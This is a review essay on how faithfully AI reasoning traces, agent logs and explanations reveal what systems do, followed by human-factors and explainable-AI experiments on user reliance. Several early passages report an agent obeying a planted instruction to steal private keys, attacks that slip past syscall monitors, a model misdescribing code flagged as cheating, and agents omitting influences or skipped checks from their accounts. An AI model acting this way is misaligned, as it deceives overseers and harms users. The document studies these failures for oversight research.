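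Traces may also become less informative for other reasons. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes press reports that OpenAI's Astra model uses a technique that lets it work outside the usual sequential reasoning. If more of a model's work happens outside the trace, even an accurate trace will leave more out.

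### What a summary leaves out

Most users of commercial products see a summary of the raw trace, written by a second model that can leave information out. If an influence is mentioned in 70 per cent of raw traces and summaries keep 80 per cent of those mentions, users will see it only 56 per cent of the time. A summary can also change the meaning of a step. "The professor says D, so I need an argument for D" might become "Considered expert opinion and confirmed D", which makes it look as if the model checked the answer when it was only looking for a way to justify it.

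These numbers and sentences are invented, but Young measured a similar loss between a model's reasoning and the final answer it writes for the user. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning traces mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6 per cent of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. People who read only the answers would have missed most of the evidence that a hint was involved, though a final answer is not a summary and need not repeat every consideration.

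Asking the model afterwards may not recover the missing reason. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserts reasons into the trace, for example that the model should avoid naming Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups have co-opted his name. These reasons changed the models' answers, but the models' later explanations often omitted them. In such cases, a user with access to both would do better to read the raw trace, which contains the cause.

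### Logs that the agent writes itself

An agent's own action log can leave out what its scripts do, even though it may seem safer to rely on than the agent's reasoning because it concerns events that somebody else could have observed. Bühler and colleagues show how much the log can omit by comparing it with the run's system calls, the requests that a program makes to the operating system when it opens a file or contacts another computer.

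In one of their tasks, an agent had to find the fabricated entries in a bibliography. One step in its log shows a few lines of code for looking up seven titles. The system calls show that this code connected 35 times to Crossref, a database of publications, but leaving those connections out of the log is harmless. In another version of the task, the researchers planted an instruction to run a script that stole the user's private keys. The log shows only one successful command, while the system calls show the script opening a key file and connecting to an unfamiliar address.

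Bühler and colleagues planted five types of attack and ran each five times. The agent carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 runs. Automatic rules applied to the system calls caught 14 of those 18 and raised no false alarms in 32 runs without an attack. All four misses came from one type of attack, where the script added a malicious destination to the project's settings. Nothing harmful would happen until the agent later sent its code there, so the run broke no rule. The researchers did not count how often logs and system calls disagree, so the study gives no error rate for logs in ordinary use.

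An agent's account of its work can also be false, as well as incomplete. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) examines runs that an automatic grader had flagged as cheating by Claude Fable 5.2. The model described its solutions so convincingly that peralice at first thought the grader was wrong, but the numbers in the descriptions differed from those in the code by enough to change what the solutions did. The testing lasted only a few days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

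An outside record would have shown what the code contained, but such records are much less useful for working out an agent's intentions. When Bühler and colleagues could not tell from the system calls what an agent was trying to do, they went back to the agent's own log.

### Checking an answer and learning its cause

A trace can be useful without being faithful. Suppose a model's output states that the sum of two odd numbers is always even, and the trace writes the numbers as 2a + 1 and 2b + 1 and shows that they add up to 2(a + b + 1), which is even. A reader who follows this can accept the conclusion even if it came from a hint and the model generated the algebra afterwards, because every step is on the page and the proof's validity does not depend on who wrote it or why.

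This helps with unfaithful traces. All of Young's hints pointed to wrong answers, so unless the official answer was itself mistaken, any trace that argued for the hinted answer must have contained a false premise, a bad step or a gap. A capable reader could have found the flaw without knowing about the hint, but less capable readers may see only a plausible argument. Palod and colleagues found that traces and summaries helped most when participants were familiar with the problem.

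A model's reasoning can also omit a suggestion that led it to the right answer. In one test in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026), a user tentatively suggests the right answer to a question the model had got wrong. The researchers collected cases in which the model switched to that answer without mentioning the suggestion in its reasoning. To do so, they had to discard only three cases in which the reasoning stated that the model had deferred to the user. Someone who checks such reasoning may rightly accept the answer but mistakenly believe that the model could have found it without help.

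For some tasks, designers can make the displayed steps produce the answer. Lyu and colleagues, in work that Young describes, have a model translate a question into a program and then run the program. Because the program produces the result, a user can see how the result came about by reading the program, but not why the model translated the question as it did. The method is of little use for open-ended questions that nobody can turn into code.

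Judging a trace by its content fails when the claim is about the system's own history, such as why the museum agent chose a seller. If the agent writes that the seller was cheapest, the user can confirm the price, but the agent may have chosen that seller because it appeared first in the search results. Claims about a source the user cannot see have a similar problem. The user could phone the museum to find out whether it is open on Saturday, but the answer would not show whether the agent had ever asked the museum.

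To learn the cause, someone usually has to go beyond the text. They could shuffle the search results and run the agent several more times to see whether it still picks the cheapest seller. Anthropic's researchers do something similar when they study misbehaviour. They treat reasoning transcripts with caution and also test how changed conditions alter what the model does. They can also take readings of a model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that such readings linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, including cases in which the model also stated its suspicion. Ordinary users have no access to these readings, and few will run an errand ten times to find out why the agent chose a seller.

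Whether the cause matters depends on what the user wants to do next. In the bibliography task, the agent correctly identified the three fabricated entries, and anyone who needed only that list could have checked those three and stopped. But Bühler and colleagues found that the agent had picked them because their identifying codes looked odd and their titles had no exact match in Crossref. Its instructions required it to look up the codes, and it had not done so. A user who assumed it had would trust its check of the next bibliography too much, because the fabricated entries there might use the titles of real papers.

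## Experiments with operators of automated systems

People may learn little from even an accurate display. Human factors researchers test this by varying how much an automated system shows the people who supervise it. In many of their experiments, a participant directs several unmanned vehicles with the help of a software agent that recommends plans, some of them wrong. The researchers compare how often participants accept the good plans and reject the bad ones when the display is sparse and when it is fuller. They usually call the amount of information shown the agent's "transparency". These experiments provide some of the best evidence that observability helps users catch errors.

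### Goals, reasons and predictions

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) divides what an agent can display into three levels. The model builds on Endsley's 1995 theory of situation awareness, which is a person's knowledge of a changing environment. In that theory, a pilot perceives the aircraft nearby, understands what their positions mean, and predicts what they will do next. Each level of the display supports one of these steps. Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 covers its reasoning and the constraints it considered. Level 3 covers its predicted outcome and the uncertainty of that prediction.

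*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) tested all three levels with unmanned vehicles. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) describes the screens used in that study. The last column of the table gives invented equivalents for the museum agent.

| Level | What the vehicle operator saw | What a museum visitor might see |
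|---|---|---|
| 1. Goals and actions | "A1 sector search on friendly boat" | Buying two tickets for Saturday on the museum's site |
| 2. Reasoning | A text box on speed, coverage, capabilities and the environment, and a wheel whose wedges stood for these factors | Chose the museum's site because other sellers add a fee |
| 3. Predicted outcome and uncertainty | "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed", with a see-through wedge and vehicle icon | Tickets should arrive within five minutes; opening hours not confirmed |

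Pictures can convey some of this faster than text. Chen and colleagues describe a map on which the vehicles that would reach the target soonest have the largest icons, and each icon's opacity shows how well the vehicle is equipped for the task. An operator can see at a glance why the agent didn't choose the nearest vehicle.

A display does not always need all three levels. According to Chen and colleagues, an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its predicted outcome, and extra information could add to the operator's workload. They do not expect trust to rise with transparency, because people who can see that an agent is unreliable should trust it less.

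### Choosing between two plans

In Mercado and colleagues' experiment, college students played the part of a vehicle operator. For every mission, the agent recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as a second choice. Each student completed three blocks of eight missions, one block with each display. Plan A was wrong in three missions per block because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report. Before each mission, the students received four messages, two of them relevant, so they could notice when Plan A was wrong.

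Bhaskara reports the acceptance and rejection rates in the first two rows below. The other rows follow from those rates and from Plan A being right in five of the eight missions.

| | Level 1 | Levels 1 and 2 | Levels 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 76% | 87% | 89% |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 55% | 67% | 81% |
| Share of all recommendations accepted | 64% | 67% | 63% |
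| Correct choices overall | 68% | 80% | 86% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.83 | 1.57 | 2.10 |

Accepting Plan A every time would have been right in 62.5 per cent of missions, and students who saw only Level 1 did little better. With the full display they chose correctly 86 per cent of the time. They accepted about the same share of recommendations with every display, so the improvement didn't come from greater caution or compliance. In Lee and See's terms, their reliance was already well calibrated overall with the sparsest display, and the fuller displays improved its resolution.

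Seeing the system's reasoning helped the students both accept correct plans and reject wrong ones. Adding information about uncertainty mostly helped with rejection, which rose by another 14 points, while acceptance of correct plans rose by only two. Mercado and colleagues found no increase in workload or response time.

The results for trust are harder to interpret. On a questionnaire, the students reported about the same trust in how the agent analysed information with every display. They trusted its decisions more with the full display than with Level 1 alone, although the agent was wrong equally often with both. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) suggests that an agent that reveals its uncertainty can earn trust in its ability to recognise its limits. That would be a good reason for more trust, but the scores alone can't show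 whether this was the reason or the students were just impressed by a fuller screen.

*The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020) reports a replication with a similar task, in which the agent managed vehicles defending a base. The researchers separated uncertainty from the other predictions and changed the layout. Participants again performed best with the most information and reported no more workload, but this time they took longer to decide. Chan (2017), in *Agent Transparency for Intelligent Target Identification in the Maritime Domain*, adds that they trusted the agent's decisions most, and found the system most usable, when the display left out the uncertainty. Choosing a display by those ratings would therefore have meant removing information that went with the best decisions.

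### A reason that helped and a detail that didn't

Wright and colleagues found a sharper conflict between ratings and performance. Participants in their experiment guided a convoy through a simulated city while watching for threats and answering messages from command. An agent called RoboLeader sometimes recommended a change of route. One group saw only the recommendation, a second also saw the reason, such as dense fog, and a third saw all this and how long ago the report of fog had arrived.

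Participants who saw only the reason accepted fewer wrong recommendations than either other group and were no more likely to reject correct ones. Adding the age of the report removed this benefit, presumably because an operator who learns that a report of fog is an hour old has to guess whether the fog has cleared.

According to Bhaskara, the group that made the fewest wrong acceptances also reported the lowest trust and gave its display the lowest usability ratings. Its trust scores were only slightly below those of the people who saw no reason. If the researchers had asked only for opinions, they would have recommended one of the two worse displays.

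In a second experiment, the researchers gave participants information about both the original route and the alternative, and the agent's reasons helped much less than in the first. When the agent gave reasons, participants who described themselves as less prone to complacency did better than the others, but the reasons seemed to harm the more complacent participants more than they helped anyone.

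This second result raises the question of how the agent's reasoning helped students in the experiment with Plans A and B. The reasoning on their screens was mostly facts about the task, such as a vehicle's speed and capabilities. Those facts may have helped students understand why the agent preferred Plan A, or they may simply have helped them compare the plans for themselves. If the second explanation is right, a list of vehicle specifications that didn't mention the agent might have worked as well. The agent's reasons helped less once people had information on both routes, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Researchers could find out by showing the same facts to two groups and telling only one that the agent had used them.

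### Asking operators what the agent will do

Questions about an agent's behaviour can show whether operators understand it, which acceptance rates cannot. In *Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member*, 60 participants monitored a robot that accompanied a squad of soldiers, and also watched for threats. The robot carried the squad's supplies and chose its own route around obstacles. At each obstacle, the researchers paused the simulation and asked about the robot's status, its reasons and what would happen next.

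Participants answered the questions about status equally well with all four displays. They were better at explaining the robot's reasons and saying what would happen next when the display included its predictions as well as its reasoning than when it included only the reasoning. Adding information about uncertainty brought no further gain. The effects were modest, with the display accounting for about 6 per cent of the variation in scores.

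These questions tested understanding directly, but the fullest displays included an icon for predicted resource use, so participants could have answered some questions about the future by remembering the icon. To show that they understood how the robot worked, they would have needed to predict its behaviour in a situation where the screen showed no prediction.

### Benefits and costs across studies

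Bhaskara's review covers five studies, including the early report of the replication and an experiment in which participants planned a route for a team of soldiers. Few of the five measured any given outcome, as the counts below show.

| Outcome | Studies that measured it | Effect of fuller displays |
|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptance and rejection | 3 | Better in one, partly better in another; the third did not report whether its differences were significant |
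| Resources used on a route | 1 | Mixed: reasoning saved fuel, but adding predictions used some of it up again |
| Situation awareness | 1 | Better, until the display added uncertainty |
| Trust | 3 | Higher in two, no overall difference in one |
| Perceived usability | 3 | Higher in one, lower with some of the fuller displays in two |
| Response time | 3 | No difference in two, longer in one of the third study's two experiments |
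| Workload | 3 | No difference in any |

Bhaskara concludes that showing an agent's reasoning seems to improve performance, but that the fullest display is not always best. Only the squad robot study tested situation awareness, and none of the five directly tested whether fuller displays gave people more accurate mental models, although that is how displays are supposed to help. The studies are also not very independent, because Chen, who helped devise the three levels, co-authored at least four of the five.

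Other experiments have produced different results for workload. In a study of target classification by Helldin and colleagues, which Chan describes, showing the system's reasoning improved performance but increased workload and decision time. In another study in Chan's review, greater transparency reduced both workload and performance.

Other research groups have since reported benefits. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, found that people managing unmanned vehicles used automated advice more accurately when the system was more transparent. They were no more accurate when they could choose how much to see than when the display was fixed. A "show details" button may therefore not solve the problem of too much information, as users may not know which details would reveal an error.

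In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, by van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 34 professional nautical navigators interpreted information from a system that steers ships away from collisions and groundings. Van de Merwe's doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that transparency affected situation awareness and task performance in this setting but not mental workload. The thesis, which also includes a systematic review of earlier studies, concludes that operators need insight into an autonomous system's reasoning.

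### From unmanned vehicles to AI assistants

The design of the task is a likely reason the fuller displays helped the participants in Mercado and colleagues' study so much, since it gave them several advantages that users of AI assistants often lack. Professional expertise can't explain the benefit, because the participants were students.

One was that the students had information that showed when the agent was wrong. If the commander's message changed the priorities and the agent's reasons reflected the old ones, a student could compare the two. Someone buying museum tickets is in a similar position if they know that the museum closes on public holidays. But people often consult an AI system because they don't know the answer, and then they have nothing to compare its reasoning with, even if it explains that reasoning clearly.

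The students also had only two options. Chan points out that they could not change a plan or reject both, so some may have chosen a plan they disliked because the other seemed worse. Having only two options also made errors easy to correct, because Plan B was the better plan whenever Plan A was wrong. In contrast, a reader who spots a mistake in a legal summary still has to work out what the law says, and the summary may contain other mistakes.

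Another advantage was that the supporting information on the screens was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong. The researchers simulated the agent and could change how much it showed, so they controlled both the recommendation and the reasons displayed for it. Nobody writes and checks a language model's reasons in advance, and the hint tests show that its reasoning trace may omit what changed its answer. A statement of uncertainty, such as the one about fog, is useful only if it tends to appear when the agent is more likely to be wrong.

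The agent in the experiment was also wrong three times in eight, far more often than most people would accept from a product. Such frequent errors give people a strong reason to read the display. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, note that unreliable automation can lead people to reject good advice, while highly reliable automation can lead them to accept bad advice.

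With a more reliable agent, more of users' rejections would be mistaken, even if they stayed just as attentive. Suppose users had the full display and accepted right and wrong recommendations at the same rates as the students, but the agent was wrong only 2 per cent of the time. Of 1,000 recommendations, they would reject about 16 of the 20 wrong ones and 108 of the 980 right ones. About one rejection in eight would be justified, compared with about four in five in the experiment. People whose objections usually turn out to be mistaken may well stop checking.

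## Experiments on explanations of AI recommendations

In these experiments, researchers show one group an AI system's recommendation alone and another group the recommendation with an explanation. Most of the experiments before 2025 used simple statistical models, small neural networks or simulated systems, so they are mainly of historical interest. More recent experiments use explanations written by language models.

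### A clear formula and an odd flat

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of flats with help from a statistical model. Everyone in an experiment saw the same flats and the same predicted prices, but only some people saw the model's formula. The formula used either two or eight features of the flat. In the two-feature version, each bathroom added $350,000 to the price and each square foot added $1,000.

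In the first two experiments, participants guessed what the model would predict, which tests understanding directly, then saw its prediction and estimated the price themselves. People who saw the two-feature formula guessed most accurately. But they followed the model's predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature black box, even though in the first experiment they said they were more confident that the model was right.

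The experiment also included a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula valued the two extra bathrooms at $700,000, with no adjustment for how unusual the flat was. Anyone who saw the formula could have spotted the problem with one multiplication, yet people who saw it corrected the model's price less than people who didn't. Seeing the formula made people worse at catching a large mistake, even though it improved their understanding.

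In the third experiment, participants priced every flat before they knew about the model, and the clear formula did no harm. The fourth experiment dropped the step of guessing the model's prediction, and the harm returned. It largely disappeared when participants saw a warning in red that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the detail in the formula distracted people from the flat. If so, a designer might help users more by pointing out unusual cases than by showing them how the model works.

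### Accepting more advice, good and bad

Many earlier studies found that explanations improved people's decisions. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, point out that the AI in those studies was more accurate than the people, who could have raised their scores just by agreeing with it more often. The researchers therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone.

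The study had 1,626 participants and used three tasks. In two of them, participants judged whether a review was positive, with beer reviews in one task and book reviews in the other. In the third, they answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. One group saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, given as a percentage. Other groups also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for the reviews and a short written argument for the LSAT.

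On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence figure were right 89 per cent of the time, and those who also saw an explanation of the recommended answer were right 88 per cent of the time. Adding an explanation did not significantly improve accuracy in any of the three tasks, even when a human expert had written it.

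The averages combine two opposite effects. When the AI was right, explaining its answer made people more accurate. When it was wrong, the explanation made them less accurate on the beer reviews and the LSAT. People accepted more of both the right and the wrong advice, which is like moving from Omar's habits towards Dana's. On the book reviews, however, explanations raised accuracy by 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could recognize the AI's mistakes in this task on their own and so learned to rely on it less.

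Explanations can also give users a wrong idea of what a system can do. In *The Illusion of Competence* (Sieker, Junker and colleagues, 2024), 160 people rated AI systems that answered questions about pictures. Participants always saw the pictures in colour, but for half of them the system had secretly received a greyscale copy. The researchers chose greyscale cases that the system got wrong and colour cases that it got right. Half the participants saw only the answers, and the other half also saw explanations.

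The table gives the average ratings for the greyscale cases, on a scale from 1 (the system clearly lacks this ability) to 5 (it clearly has it). Each range covers four combinations of system and picture set.

| Ability | Answers only | Answers with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing colours | 1.69–1.84 | 1.93–2.36 |
| Recognizing shapes | 2.08–2.31 | 2.53–2.95 |
| Recognizing materials | 1.71–2.11 | 2.32–2.82 |
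| Understanding the scene | 1.83–2.16 | 2.23–2.61 |
| Overall competence | 1.60–1.91 | 1.88–2.21 |

The higher ratings for shapes may be fair, because a greyscale picture still shows shapes. The ratings for colour should have stayed the same or fallen, but they rose too. The explanations hid the fault because the systems guessed colours from the question or the context. When asked about yellow objects, one system justified its wrong answer by mentioning a large yellow cylinder, although its copy of the picture contained no yellow.

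The ratings remained low even with explanations, so participants did notice that something was wrong. They saw a mixture of systems, in both colour and greyscale cases, and rated each answer separately. Someone who used a single faulty system for a week might work out that it couldn't detect colour.

### The cost of checking

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they would gain by getting it right. If checking an explanation takes about as much work as doing the task, they may as well accept the AI's answer or ignore it. An explanation should reduce overreliance when it makes checking much easier.

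They tested this in five maze-solving experiments with 731 people. Each maze had four exits, only one of which could be reached from the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was normally right 80 per cent of the time. In some conditions, it also showed a path to that exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

An example with invented times applies the account to these mazes. Someone who accepts every suggestion gets 80 per cent of the mazes right. Someone who checks each path, and solves the maze alone whenever the path goes through a wall, gets them all right if they make no mistakes. At 50 cents per right answer, checking is worth 0.2 × 50 = 10 cents a maze. A person who values their time at 12 cents a minute should be willing to spend up to 50 seconds a maze on checking.

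| | Solving every maze alone | Checking the path and solving only if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Easy maze, highlighted path | 10 s | 8 + 0.2 × 10 = 10 s |
| Hard maze, highlighted path | 120 s | 15 + 0.2 × 120 = 39 s |
| Hard maze, path described in words | 120 s | 100 + 0.2 × 120 = 124 s |

Solving the easy maze alone is worth this person's time, so the highlighted path makes no difference. In the hard maze, the highlighted path cuts the time needed to check the AI's suggestion to under 50 seconds, so the person checks it. A path written as "left, up, right" and so on takes too long to trace, so the person accepts whatever the AI suggests. If a right answer pays only 1 cent, checking is worth only one second of the person's time, so the person accepts every suggestion.

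In maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, highlighted paths reduced overreliance in the hard mazes but not in the easy or medium ones. Written paths did no better than no explanation. Overreliance fell when the researchers raised the bonus from 1 cent to 50 cents. But highlighted paths also helped in the first experiment, which paid no bonus, so money was not the only motive.

In one exploratory condition, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and overreliance fell to zero. Only 15 people saw this version, but the result suggests that people don't accept an answer they know is wrong. However, every wrong suggestion in these experiments came with a visibly impossible path. The systems that Sieker and colleagues tested gave no such signal, so users might have gained little by reading the explanations more carefully.

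### Whether an explanation settles the answer

Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only as far as it lets people verify the recommended answer. A highlighted path through a maze does this because anyone can follow it to the exit. Highlighted words in a review are just as easy to read, but they don't settle whether the review is positive, because the surrounding sentences may outweigh them. The effort needed to read an explanation is therefore a poor guide to its value unless reading it also settles whether the answer is right.

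The two accounts overlap, because Fok and Weld also accept that an explanation can help by making verification easier, even if it doesn't make it complete. The cost account also gives a reason why the same explanation works better when more is at stake. According to the verifiability account, there are some questions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, where a user could not confirm the answer from an explanation however much money or effort they spent.

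A highlighted path can prove that an exit is reachable, but a path that goes through a wall doesn't prove that the exit is unreachable, because there might be another route. Fok and Weld also consider a maze with three reachable exits, where the task is to find the nearest. If the AI recommends exit A and draws a 40-step path to it, the user can confirm that the path is open but can't tell whether exit B is only 35 steps away. They predict that this explanation would not help, but that showing the shortest path to each exit would. They did not test the prediction, and even with all three paths the user would have to trust that no shorter route to B exists.

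The flat-price experiments fit this account well. The formula let people check the model's arithmetic and so predict its output, but it gave them no way to confirm what a flat was worth.

As evidence, Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies. They judge that the explanation let people verify the AI's recommendation in five of them, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In 21 others, the two together did no better than whichever was better alone. In the remaining three, they did do better, but people might have done as well with only the recommendation and a confidence figure.

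This pattern depends on Fok and Weld's own judgement of which explanations allowed verification, and they knew the results when they made it. Some of the results are also open to dispute. Bansal and colleagues, including Fok and Weld, had earlier listed one of the five successes, a trivia quiz study, among studies in which the AI would have done better alone.

Fok and Weld also object to the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which is to accept right advice and reject wrong advice. Suppose an AI predicts that two identical loan applicants will repay, and only one does. By that definition, a bank clerk who accepted both predictions relied on the AI appropriately in one case and inappropriately in the other, though nothing distinguished the two. Fok and Weld would instead ask whether the clerk relied on the AI's prediction or their own judgment according to which was more likely to be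 right. This is a fairer way to judge the clerk, but a bank that wants to know whether its clerks can catch the AI's errors still has to compare their decisions with whether applicants repaid.

### Making people think first

People may also fail to catch errors because they don't read the explanation closely. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tried to change this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) with three "cognitive forcing" designs, which interrupt quick judgements. In one, people had to click to see the AI's suggestion and explanation. In another, they had to make their own choice first and could then revise it. In the third, they had to wait 30 seconds.

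The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replaced it with a lower-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. Those who used the forcing designs accepted fewer wrong suggestions than those who saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, but they still accepted some that they would have avoided without the AI. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, the designs also made people accept fewer right suggestions, so part of the effect may have been a general reluctance to follow the AI.

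As in the RoboLeader experiment, users' ratings conflicted with their performance. They gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, which they found harder to use and trusted less. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most from these designs.

### Explanations written by language models

Chatbots usually give supporting details with their answers, even when users don't ask for them. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested how these details affect users. They had 308 people answer difficult factual questions with help from a fictional chatbot called Theta. The researchers had prepared Theta's responses with real AI products, varying whether the answer was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether it included links to sources.

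Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, as in most of Bansal and colleagues' tasks. Sources raised acceptance of right answers, though by less than explanations did, and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, which suggests that people became more sensitive to whether an answer was right. This fits the verifiability account, since a link lets users check the chatbot's answer against an outside source. Explanations and sources both made people more confident in their own answers and less likely to ask a follow-up question.

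Some of Theta's explanations contradicted themselves, and people accepted fewer wrong answers with these than with no explanation. Kim and colleagues did not deliberately insert the contradictions, so the questions where they occurred may also have differed in other ways. Users can't count on such clues, because only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) also reports that explanations increased reliance on an AI's predictions. Much of the increase came in cases where the prediction was wrong, and people's overall accuracy hardly changed. The researchers had not planned the separate analysis of wrong predictions, so it is weaker evidence than Kim and colleagues' preregistered result.

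Explanations do not always make people more confident. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's average confidence in their decisions, on a seven-point scale, was 5.78 if they saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, 5.70 if they saw an explanation of its verdict, and 5.78 if they saw no explanation. The three groups also gave similar ratings of how much they relied on the AI.

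Explanations may also help in some tasks but not in others. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) begins with visual puzzles in which people work out the missing panel of a pattern. Twenty-seven students answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy was 37.0 per cent alone, 49.8 per cent after the answer and 48.8 per cent after the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer but rose when they saw the explanation, even though the explanation did not make them more accurate.

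In two further experiments, each student saw only one kind of display. The AI was right on six out of ten questions. The table shows how often students accepted its right answers and how often they replaced its wrong answers with the right ones, which Cohen and colleagues call recovery. "Probabilities" means the display showed the AI's estimated probability for each possible answer.

| Task and display | Right answers accepted | Recovery from wrong answers | Accuracy |
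|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles, AI's prose explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Visual puzzles, probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT, recommendation only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT, AI's prose explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT, expert's prose explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT, probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the visual puzzles, students recovered from the AI's wrong answers more than twice as often with probabilities as with prose. But each group had only 20 students, who each saw four wrong answers, so there were about 30 recoveries out of 80 chances with probabilities and 13 out of 80 with prose. A test across all four AI displays gave p = .055, meaning that differences at least this large would arise by chance about once in 18 experiments if the displays were equally good. The two groups also received answers from different AI models,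 and one model's wrong answers may have been easier to correct. The result justifies a larger experiment but doesn't establish that prose makes errors harder to catch.

On the visual puzzles, students who read prose rated their understanding at 4.10 out of 5 and those who saw probabilities rated theirs at 4.21, so the students' own ratings would not have revealed a problem.

On the LSAT questions, the AI's prose explanations gave the best results on every measure. Students who read them were the only group to beat the AI's accuracy of 60 per cent, though they still corrected fewer than half of its mistakes. The advantage in accuracy was statistically significant. The evidence on correcting mistakes is less certain, because the paper prints the same test statistic for both measures, and one is probably a misprint.

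Cohen and colleagues suggest that written arguments suit verbal problems, but that readers have to translate them into shapes and positions for a visual puzzle. The probabilities were also less informative on the LSAT, where the AI often gave wrong answers a very high probability. These reasons are plausible, but the two experiments also used different AI models, so we cannot tell from them which difference mattered.

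The LSAT result complicates the account of Fok and Weld, who had classed the LSAT explanations in Bansal and colleagues' study as not allowing verification. Cohen and colleagues took their expert explanations from that study, and those helped much less than ChatGPT's. A fuller or clearer argument may let readers check an answer that they couldn't check from a two-sentence one. If so, verifiability depends on the quality of the explanation as well as on the task.

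### Pooled effects on performance

With results this mixed, a meta-analysis, which pools many experiments, can estimate the average effect. Researchers first put the results on a common scale, often Hedges' g, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group, with a small correction for small samples. At a g of 0.5, a randomly chosen member of the higher-scoring group outscores a randomly chosen member of the other about 64 per cent of the time. At 0.1, the figure is about 53 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance.

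*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 studies from 27 articles on explainable AI (XAI). People who received AI recommendations with explanations did better than people with no help (g = 0.52), but that figure combines the benefits of the recommendation and the explanation. They did only slightly better than people who received the recommendation alone (g = 0.09, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16).

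Even this small benefit may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study for its risk of bias, for example from unclear random assignment or selective reporting. The average effect was 0.28 in studies with a high risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05 in those with a low risk. The average for low-risk studies did not differ significantly from zero. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect fell to 0.07 and its confidence interval included zero.

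Haag compared explanations that show which features influenced the AI, those that give similar examples and those that show what would have changed the answer, and found no significant difference between them. This does not contradict Vasconcelos and colleagues' finding that a highlighted path worked better than a written one, because they compared how easy the same content was to check, which Haag's categories do not measure.

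*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experimental studies to compare a person working with an AI against whichever of the two did better alone. On average, the combination did worse (effect size g = −0.23). It did better when the person was more accurate than the AI, and worse when the AI was more accurate.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their earlier analysis with generative AI only. They used AI agents to find and read the studies, and collected 1,955 effects from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53, compared with 0.64 in the earlier analysis). In the smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35).

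In the newer analysis, people gained more over working alone when the AI was the stronger partner. This is compatible with the earlier finding, which compared the pair with whichever partner did better alone. Suppose a person scores 70 alone, the AI scores 90 and they score 85 together. The person has gained 15 points, but the pair does 5 points worse than the AI alone. If the person scores 80 alone, the AI 70 and the pair 83, the person gains only 3 points, but the pair beats both.

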